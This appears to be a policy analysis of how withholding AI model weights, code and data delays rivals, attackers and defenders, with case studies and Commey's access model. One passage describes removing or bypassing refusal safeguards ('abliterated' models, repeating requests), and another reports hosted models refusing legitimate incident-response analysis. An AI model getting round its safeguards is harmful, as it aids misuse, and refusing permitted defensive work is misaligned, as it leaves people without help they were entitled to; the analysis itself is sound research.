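In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to quantify the effect of withholding parts of language models. He studied nine models similar to GPT-3 and recorded what each developer had published. He then compared project timelines, consulted people who had trained large models, and estimated how much faster a project would have gone with a part it lacked, or how much slower without a part that had been published. He gave each estimate a 90% interval, meaning a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

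His main examples were two projects to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and Meta released OPT-175B that May.

| Part | Who was affected | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, published | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | Saved 8% of the computing cost | 1% to 20% |
| Hyperparameters, published | EleutherAI | Saved 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
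| Training code, withheld | EleutherAI | Cost 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code, withheld | Meta | Cost 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Data and the code to prepare it, withheld | EleutherAI | Cost 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

Estimates like the 8% figure depend heavily on judgement. Cottier first guessed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of the computing cost of a new model. A researcher who had trained large models told him about 10%. He gave the researcher's estimate three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, then halved the result because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other published models. He put the saving at $440,000 for a replication that cost about $6 million in computing, with an interval from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

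The code estimates are based on calendar time. EleutherAI's code repository was active for more than a year before the release, but most contributors worked far less than full time, so two calendar months represent much less than two months of full-time work. Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks, and the company already had engineers and code. Cottier said he was highly uncertain about all these figures, and they seem best read as orders of magnitude. Even so, the same missing code probably took one group about four times as long to reproduce as it took the other.

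OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, about twenty months before EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a much smaller model. Even if the delays from missing code and missing data are added together, they account for only about three of those months. Most of the remaining gap must have come from other things, such as finding hardware, learning to train at that scale, and deciding to try. Cottier likewise thought that limited computing power and talent held back new models more than limited access to existing weights did.

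He also found that nearly all the developers disclosed their models' architecture and hyperparameters. Five of the nine withheld their training code, only EleutherAI released its full dataset, and until OPT-175B no developer had given outsiders the weights of a model in GPT-3's class. Cottier suggested that companies published the architecture and hyperparameters because detailed papers make results credible and attract researchers who want recognition for their work. The code, data and weights had more obvious commercial value.

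He thought the developers should have done the reverse if they wanted to slow their rivals. A leading company already had its own code and datasets, so it gained little from another company's, especially if they were published a year or more later. He was 90% confident that publishing code that late sped up the top developers by no more than a month. But even a leading company might lack a better method or a set of tested hyperparameters. His table fits this argument only partly, since the missing code mattered more for EleutherAI than the published hyperparameters did. But EleutherAI was a volunteer group, and his argument was about leading companies.

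That pattern dates from 2020 to 2022. Cottier gave 70% odds that the top three developers would publish less each year. Consistent with that forecast, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, training method, data and amount of compute used.

### Different bottlenecks for different actors

For someone who cannot train a large model, the weights are the bottleneck, and even a complete recipe is of little use.

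If an organisation could train a model itself, getting the weights saves it one training run. Know-how saves it money on that run and on every later one. The organisation may also lack computing power, in which case a more efficient training method is the most valuable thing a rival could publish.

Cottier estimated that releasing the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM, another open model from 2022, would at least double the amount of research on such models, mainly because many more people could experiment with them. He expected the releases to have almost no effect on how fast the leading developers built more capable models.

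A developer worried about misuse by individuals should therefore concentrate on the weights, and need not worry much about a recipe that only large organisations can use. If it fears a rival company or a well-funded state programme, it has more reason to guard the recipe. The recipe can still help individuals indirectly if a large organisation uses it to build a similar model and then releases the weights to everyone. In the formula for individuals, that release is represented by *S*, which the recipe has shortened.

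### AlphaFold 3

The attempts to rebuild AlphaFold 3 are the best-documented recent example of reproducing a model, because many skilled teams began at about the same time and published their results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, which is useful for designing drugs. DeepMind published a paper and pseudocode (an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols), but not working code or weights. Scientists could request up to ten predictions a day through a website.

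DeepMind's reasons were mainly commercial. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind had developed the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company under the same owner, which kept the commercial rights. The case therefore tells us a good deal about how quickly experts can rebuild a system from its description, but little about people who intend harm.

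Many scientists objected. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter that more than 1,000 people eventually signed, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues predicted that turning the pseudocode into working code with similar performance would take "months of effort". DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months, and on 11 November 2024 it published the code for non-commercial use. Goddard (2024) reported that day, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that anyone who wanted the weights had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval.

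By then several other teams had finished or nearly finished.

| Date | Model and team | What the team released |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | HelixFold3, Baidu | Code and weights for non-commercial use |
| September 2024 | Chai-1, Chai Discovery | Weights and the code to run them, without training code |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, MIT | Weights, training code and data, with commercial use allowed |
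| November 2024 | Protenix, ByteDance | Code and weights, at first for non-commercial use |
| October 2025 | OpenFold3-preview, the OpenFold project | A preview model; training data followed in March 2026 |

The letter's estimate held up well. The first versions took three or four months, and a fully open one took six.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, compared their model with AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 on 66 structures from a prediction competition and 541 others. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, which they attributed to its extra training data for RNA and DNA. For contacts between two proteins, or between a protein and a drug-like molecule, the differences were within the margin of error. A later version, Boltz-1x, corrected a fault in the original, and about 97% of its predictions passed tests for physical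 plausibility, compared with roughly 58% for AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-1 and Chai-1 did less well in independent tests on harder problems. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* tested predictions of how antibodies and the receptors on immune cells bind to their targets, and found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat both models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found that Boltz-2, released in June 2025, improved on Boltz-1 but remained slightly below AlphaFold 3.

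In February 2026 ByteDance's team claimed on the Protenix project page that its new version beat AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests while matching its training-data cutoff date, model size and computing budget per prediction. Later models seem to have gone further. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports success rates between 67% and 76% for three of them on a set of antibody problems, compared with a published 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Tamarind sells access to such models, and it compared its own runs with someone else's earlier result for AlphaFold 3. It also warns that a different test, with an early cutoff date, gives a fairer comparison, since newer models may have seen recent structures during training.

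Withholding AlphaFold 3 delayed outsiders by about half a year if they wanted a good general tool, and by perhaps 21 months if they needed its accuracy on antibodies. A developer would have to decide in advance which of these two capabilities it was concerned about.

### Why some teams needed longer

OpenFold is an academic project, co-founded by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, to rebuild the AlphaFold models with everything public. It took nearly three times as long as the MIT team to publish even a preview, partly because it tried to reproduce more.

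DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on tens of millions of structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. OpenFold set out to regenerate that collection. OpenFold's business development manager told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi estimated that the dataset accounted for around $15 million of it, making data by far the most expensive part of this system. Data was cheap relative to the other parts of the language models that Cottier studied, and EleutherAI's volunteers assembled their dataset without any funding, so a developer cannot assume that a ranking of components from one field applies to another.

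Wohlwend and colleagues at MIT avoided most of the work of producing data by using less of it. They used about 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold had already published for an earlier project, along with the public archive of laboratory-measured structures. They also trained for fewer steps on smaller batches. They calculate that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing time as their model, and attribute some of the saving to their own improvements.

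That earlier dataset depended on the weights of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had published in 2021 while keeping the training code and some of the processed data. The raw data was all public, but OpenFold needed four million hours of donated computing to process it again. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) records that OpenFold then used DeepMind's weights to generate more training examples, because training a model from scratch for that purpose would have cost too much. The AlphaFold 2 weights thus helped outsiders replace the missing data, first for AlphaFold 2 and later for AlphaFold 3.

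The same project found that the AlphaFold 2 design reaches as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. An actor that could use a slightly worse model would need only a small fraction of the original computing power. Other uses require the last few points of accuracy, so the difficulty of reproducing the model again depends on how accurate it needs to be.

Missing know-how also slowed OpenFold3. AlQuraishi said that his team largely replicated AlphaFold 2 with its first training run, but that AlphaFold 3 needed more "nursing". The newer model handles several kinds of molecule, and improving predictions for one often makes them worse for another. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the team also had to guess technical settings that nobody had specified. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium reported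 performance competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most of the types of prediction it tested.

Conditions for reproduction were favourable because the teams were among the best in their field, the paper was detailed, and drug companies were eager to help. A less skilled group, or one that had to work in secret, would probably have needed longer, though it could also have waited six months and downloaded Boltz-1.

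### Open versions of reasoning models

A similar case occurred with language models in 2025. In September 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning traces and did not explain the training method in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the method but not the training data or the training code.

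Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University then tried to repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DAPO*, published in March 2025, describes the result. With DeepSeek's published method, they scored 30 points on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same starting model. They concluded that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details. After changing several parts of the procedure, they reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and they released their code and data. The omitted details thus accounted for 17 points, and a strong team replaced them within about two months.

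Cheaper projects received more attention but reproduced less. TinyZero, by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same kind of training to teach a small model a number game for under $30. This demonstrated the principle, but the resulting model could not have replaced R1. Other groups skipped reinforcement learning and trained existing models on traces from stronger ones. This is distillation, which belongs under *Q* in the formula.

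All these projects began with open weights that another company had paid to train. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's reasoning stage at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. An estimate of the cost of reproducing a reasoning model should include the larger figure only if no equally good base model is available to download. By November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, had published Olmo 3, a family of models that includes a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, together with its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders could then follow the whole process for a model of that quality, though not for the best models.

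### How the cost falls over time

Any estimate of *R* goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% interval 5 to 14 months). In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was by then improving about fourfold a year.

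The effect on an actor with a fixed budget is simple to calculate. If a training run costs *C* today, the actor has *B* to spend, and the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, it has to wait

*t* = log(*C*/*B*) / log(*f*) years

before it can afford the run. Take an invented run that costs $64 million and an actor with $4 million, a sixteenth as much. If the cost halves every eight months, it must wait for four halvings, or 32 months. With a fourfold improvement each year it waits 24. Cheaper hardware would shorten both. Training time comes on top, and long before then someone with more money may have released a substitute.

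*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that small actors benefit less than these averages imply. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements from the same period in small experiments. Together with others from the literature, these explained less than a hundredfold gain, compared with earlier estimates of about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from changes that help larger models more, above all the move to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. If they are right, an average drawn from large training runs overstates how fast the cost of reproducing a small model falls, and a developer should use figures for models about the size it is concerned about.

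An efficiency gain that a company keeps secret lowers only that company's costs until others find it or it leaks, while a published method helps everyone who has the computing power to use it. Amodei's figure probably reflects some methods that outsiders do not have.

AI agents are also making code faster to write. Hatta describes how Dan Blanchard, the long-time maintainer of chardet, a program that detects a text file's encoding, used an AI agent to rewrite it from scratch in about five working days in March 2026. An analysis reportedly found less than 1.3% structural overlap with earlier versions. Blanchard knew the program well and the old code was public, so this was much easier than reconstructing secret training code from a paper. Hatta expects the largest systems to remain hard to rewrite this way for the longest. But in the worked example, if an AI agent cut the two months for code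 to two weeks, data collection would become the slower task. Withholding the code would then add no delay unless the developer published the data.

### Two ways to get the estimate wrong

Developers can easily misjudge how hard a part is to reproduce if they go by their own budget. A large company may regard a $5 million training run as cheap and conclude that anyone could repeat it, although most individuals and university groups could not. It may also overestimate the difficulty by counting everything it spent, including money for abandoned designs, failed runs and salaries for research that led nowhere. Others can avoid those expenses because they already know which design worked.

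An outsider's own budget is also a poor guide to what they can reproduce, because outsiders can pool their resources. Wankowicz and colleagues worried that training was becoming too expensive for academic institutions. Six months later, a university group produced Boltz-1, and OpenFold found 37 partners to share the $17 million cost of its larger effort. Split equally, that is about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI points out is less than a drug company would pay to license a commercial model. In 2019, two recent graduates had replicated GPT-2 with free cloud computing. The relevant budget is the largest one the named actor could plausibly gather, including gifts from people who want the same thing.

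It is also easy to measure reproduction time from the publication of the components and overlook the help competitors got from the announcement. As Smyth and Tolman recognised, an announcement tells competitors that a goal is achievable, which makes it easier for them to justify spending money on it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 also included charts showing that results improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computation for each answer, which gave competitors a rough idea of where to look.

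It is hard to measure how much such hints speed others up. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 appeared, but it had published the reinforcement-learning technique behind R1 in early 2024, so it might have released R1 at about the same time without any hints from o1. The influence of AlphaFold 3 is clearer, because the teams explicitly set out to rebuild it and used its reported results as their target. A developer that wants a realistic figure should therefore estimate *R* for a competitor that has read the announcement, and count the months from the day the announcement appears.

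## Deciding whether withholding delays the right people

An estimate of delay applies to one named actor, but withholding affects many actors at once. Withholding a model's weights might delay a criminal group by six months and a hospital's security team by two years. Withholding protects people only if it delays likely attackers more than it delays defenders. A developer can therefore start by estimating the delay *D* for the most likely attackers and the most likely defenders, then comparing the two. The comparison isn't enough to decide the question, because a month's delay can matter far more to one group than to another.

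### What attackers and defenders gain from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They considered only security, not the general benefits of open science, so a developer could agree that a paper helps attackers more and still have good reason to publish it.

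How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from another attacker who did. To use it, they have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else the misuse requires. A publication may contain everything an attack needs, or it may be a small input to a large and expensive project. Attackers can also use defensive research to evade defenses. For example, someone with a program that detects machine-written text can use it to produce text that escapes detection.

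The people who gain most from publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range differs by component. A new scientific idea mainly helps strong groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong groups could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot pay for training.

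Defenders also have to be able to understand and use what they read, and they too might have found it without help. But they then need a remedy, so Shevlane and Dafoe add three more questions:

- How many more people would work on a remedy after publication?
- Does a good remedy exist at all?
- How hard would it be to get everyone to adopt it?

In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, and building managers would have had to change their locks one by one. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where a centrifuge design helps a country make bomb material but does not help anyone build better bunkers.

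### Why the norms of software security may not carry over

OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, calling the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics drew their arguments from the same field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two people who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several months.

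Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides had borrowed too freely from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw by themselves. Much AI misuse instead exploits the ordinary ways people deal with one another. Criminals had already used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no patch can remove.

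Automatic detection is the usual proposal for such cases, but a company that wanted to catch fake voices might have to monitor its employees' calls, and would wrongly flag some real voices. Detection can also get harder as attackers adapt. Grover's developers ran the fake news articles it generated through their own detector. The articles that got through were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

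When GPT-2 was released, the main worry was generated text. Newer models can find flaws in software, and because those flaws can be patched, the norms of software security suit these models better than they suited GPT-2. Defenders are in a much weaker position in biology, since some viruses still have no vaccine. A general-purpose model may be useful in both fields, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot limit their use to one.

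### Marginal risk

An attacker who can already do the same harm with a freely available model gains nothing from another release. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what substitutes already made possible. They traced both the benefits and the harms of open weights to two features, easy customisation and weak monitoring. A hospital, for instance, may want to process patient records with a model that nobody else can monitor.

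Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. According to Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. That score alone would be a reason for concern, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well, so most of that ability was already available to anyone. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could still add some capability, and the company went ahead.

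Such a comparison depends on the baseline. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each step can look small while the total risk keeps growing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. This seems the right question for governments, or for companies that could agree on a common policy. But a developer that cannot influence the others has to take their releases as given, and it protects nobody by withholding what is already public.

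Estimating marginal risk also requires specifying the attacker. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Time horizon matters especially for withholding, because a four-month delay could ruin a plan tied to a particular date but would hardly affect a state programme planned to last ten years.

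### Commey's model of who gets delayed

Commey, whose definition of delay the earlier estimates used, put several of these factors into a mathematical model. The model covers only the release of weights and assumes that the developer's policy on data and training code stays the same. Apart from the laboratory itself, it has three groups of actors:

- **Sophisticated adversaries** can pursue a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model, through theft, distillation or the other routes described earlier.
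- **Opportunistic adversaries** lack those means, and their number grows as public access gets easier.
- **Distributed defenders** are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems.

The laboratory can choose between four policies:

1. controlled access, in which it hosts the model or admits only approved users;
2. a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model some time before the public;
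3. immediate release of the weights with default safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests;
4. immediate release with minimal restrictions.

As in the earlier formula, λ is constant, but here it is the rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute under controlled access. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. He chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them.

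He then calculates how much time each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

He sets ρ at 0.35. A group that had the model from the start would get 2.86 discounted years of use. Under restriction, the sophisticated adversaries get 2.09 and the defenders 1.90. Because *A* always rises with λ, restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders, on average, exactly when they find substitutes faster. With these rates, the defenders would still get a substitute first about 42% of the time.

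Release removes the wait, so it adds most for the group least likely to have found a substitute already. If the model has usefulness *q* to a group, release increases that group's expected capability at time *t* by

*q* · e^(−λt).

With Commey's rates, one year and equal usefulness of 1, the gains are as follows.

| Group | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 0.39 |
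| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic adversaries, if λ is near 0 | near 0% | nearly 1 |

Release thus helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunists most. With other values, sophisticated adversaries gain more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and these adversaries at 0.2, the adversaries gain 3.7 times as much from release as defenders do. And if a model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, the adversaries can gain more even when they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders.

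To compare policies, Commey puts a value on each group's gains and also accounts for the other benefits of access, misuse by opportunists, and the harm from being unable to recall published weights. In a simplified version, he shows that there can be a threshold for how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, above which broad release is better than controlled access. The faster they find substitutes, the less the laboratory can deny them by withholding, while defenders lose just as much. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, for instance, withholding doesn't reduce what that state can do, and could be justified only by the misuse it prevents by others.

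But the threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, control is better no matter how fast sophisticated adversaries move, and if the benefits of access are large enough, release is always better. A developer therefore cannot justify release just by showing that sophisticated attackers will get a substitute before defenders do.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

A defender-first window gives selected defenders a real head start only if they put their protection in place before two other events, the public release and the adversary's acquisition of a substitute. Suppose that defenders finish at a rate μ per year, the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years. The probability density of the defenders finishing at time *t* is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary is still without a substitute then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two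 and adding up over the whole window gives

μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The bracketed term on the right is the share of that chance that remains when the window has length τ.

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. A fast adversary with a rate of 3 per year would need four months on average. Against that adversary, the defenders' chance of success is 0.34 with a three-month window and 0.45 with a twelve-month one. Most of this improvement comes in the first six months, as the first row of the table shows.

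| Defenders' rate μ | Adversary's rate λ | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 (Commey's baseline) | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Extending the window from three months to a year is well worth considering against a slow adversary, but the developer would do better to help defenders work faster if the adversary is fast. In that case, defenders working twice as fast have a better chance with a three-month window than they had with a year-long window at their original speed.

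Constant rates again allow success on the first day, so they probably overstate the early danger from a fast adversary. If the adversary always needed exactly four months, a three-month window would succeed with probability 0.46 and a four-month window with probability 0.57. Extending the window further would add nothing.

These figures describe one representative defender. If software runs in ten thousand organisations, many of them will finish later than average, and those outside the selected group cannot start until someone sends them a patch. The formula also ignores leaks from the recipients and patches that don't work. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a calendar date.

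### Which policy does best

With all inputs at their starting values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which is only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating this length as advice, since it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed.

He then varied 13 inputs together and recorded the best policy at each of 2,048 combinations. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. Many of the differences were tiny. In 118 of the 642 combinations where the window was best, its lead was less than 0.01, while the median lead was 0.227.

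These shares measure how often each policy won across the ranges of values Commey chose, not the probability that a policy is right. Controlled access won 7.7% of the combinations when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them, nearly as many as safeguarded release at 33.4%. He did not estimate the values from data, and the work is a single-author preprint.

At least within these ranges, the case for controlled access depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly a state or a large criminal group could find a substitute. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of the combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. The difference was smaller for sophisticated adversaries, from 25.3% in the quarter where they were slowest to 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest.

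### What the lag of open models measures

The closest thing to data on substitutes is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; it had earlier put the lag at three months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 Epoch AI's researchers found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

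For cyber capability alone, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the newer range on two tests of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

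AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It cautions that its result does not predict when open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

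These lags compare the release dates of two models, whereas λ in Commey's formulas describes how long a particular actor takes to get a working substitute. Converting a four-month lag directly would give a rate of 3, the same as the fast adversary in the example, but that rate may not fit a particular actor. A state that steals the weights may have them before the closed model is public. A small organisation may wait well beyond the open release, because it still needs hardware (Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3), skilled staff and perhaps legal approval.

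The lag also doesn't show which side benefits, since an open release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Any difference between λ for adversaries and λ for defenders must come from their other routes to the capability and from how fast they can put a model to use. Commey lists both groups' acquisition times among the quantities nobody has measured.

### People with no other route

Withholding may matter most for opportunistic misusers. They cannot break into a laboratory or run a large distillation project, so while a model stays closed, they mostly have to do without it or use it under the host's supervision. When people argued that states could build their own text generators anyway, Shevlane and Dafoe replied that states may well be the hardest actors to affect, but a developer should consider the whole population of wrongdoers. A determined government may get the model regardless,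 but that does not weaken the case for withholding it from opportunistic misusers.

Commey suggests that the rate at which opportunists find substitutes may be close to zero. That seems too low while other developers keep publishing strong models, because an opportunist only has to wait for the next one. The open-model lag is therefore a better guide to this group's delay than to any other group's, though it leaves out the time needed to find or rent hardware. If the lag in cyber capabilities is four to seven months, opportunists would find substitutes at a rate of roughly 1.7 to 3 a year. By Commey's formula, release would then add between 0.05 and 0.18 to what opportunists could do a year later, instead of nearly 1. Withholding would still delay them by several months, which is useful if defenders can patch their systems in that time. It would help much less against a danger that takes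 years to guard against.

Cost is unlikely to stop attackers once the weights are public. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised model prices and exclude the attacker's time and everything else an attack requires.

Commey's results for safeguarded release depend on default safeguards deterring many opportunists. He assumes the safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, and he varies that figure from 30% to 85% in the wider search. He says sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but casual users often won't bother.

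Even the lower figure may be too high. Casual users don't have to remove safeguards themselves if someone else has already done it. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results for that word. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. None of this measures how many people give up at the first refusal, which is the number used in Commey's model. But if that number is close to zero, safeguarded release loses much of its advantage over controlled access.

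### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026, people began arguing publicly about who gets delayed, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

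On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations issued Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. CBS News later counted more than 70 companies behind it, and the total had passed 270 by the time Microsoft stopped adding names. OpenAI also signed, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it on the opposing side two days before the letter appeared.

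The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. On security, they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than a few companies can. In Commey's terms, they assumed that sophisticated adversaries find substitutes quickly, that many defenders do not, and that wide participation adds a lot of protection. If all three assumptions are true, withholding mainly delays defenders, but the signatories gave no figures for any of them.

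Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not sign, and replied within days on the company's website. He rejected a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not it published the weights. He therefore wanted to slow such governments by restricting their supply of chips and stopping large-scale distillation.

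He disagreed with the letter more directly on his second concern, the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. A capable model, he wrote, might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas a defence would take years to organise. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues more firmly that the balance generally favours attackers and that people would die while others developed a vaccine.

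The two sides were largely arguing about different attacks. The signatories' example was computer security, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw within weeks. Amodei was discussing a pandemic, where the remedy is slow even if everyone has the model. Each side could be right about its own example. A developer whose model is dangerous in both fields would then have to weigh the gain to software defenders against the biological risk, and the possible size of a pandemic is a strong reason to give that risk more weight.

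They also had different defenders in mind. AISI's idea of preparation time suits a bank or government agency that can already use the best closed models. The letter is more persuasive for organisations that lack that access, or whose provider blocks legitimate work. The same month, Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in had to switch to an open-weight model because hosted models refused to analyse the attack.

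Companies on both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who warned that safety rules could protect the largest AI companies from competition. Anthropic sells hosted access, so it would gain from limits on open models, although Amodei wrote that protection from competition had never been his aim. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable as open models spread.

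Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models to settle such questions before release. These tests can show how much a model would help with an attack, but they are much less useful for estimating how soon the attacker would have found a substitute or how long a hospital would take to install a patch.

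## Choosing which parts to publish and which to keep

After estimating who would be delayed, a developer has to decide what to do with particular files. Whittlestone and Ovadya split that decision into what to release, when, and to whom. They add that researchers made such choices long before many of them worried about misuse, since few published everything another group would need to rerun their work. Developers who worry about misuse have tried releasing several combinations of parts, each of which relies on a different obstacle to misuse.

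### Small models first

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the largest version could continue a short prompt for several mostly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper, the smallest of the model's four versions, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people could use them to write fake news articles, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media.

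The plan to release the rest in stages came later. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to Shevlane, the company first called the arrangement a "staged release" in May.

| 2019 | Number of weights | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first detection method |
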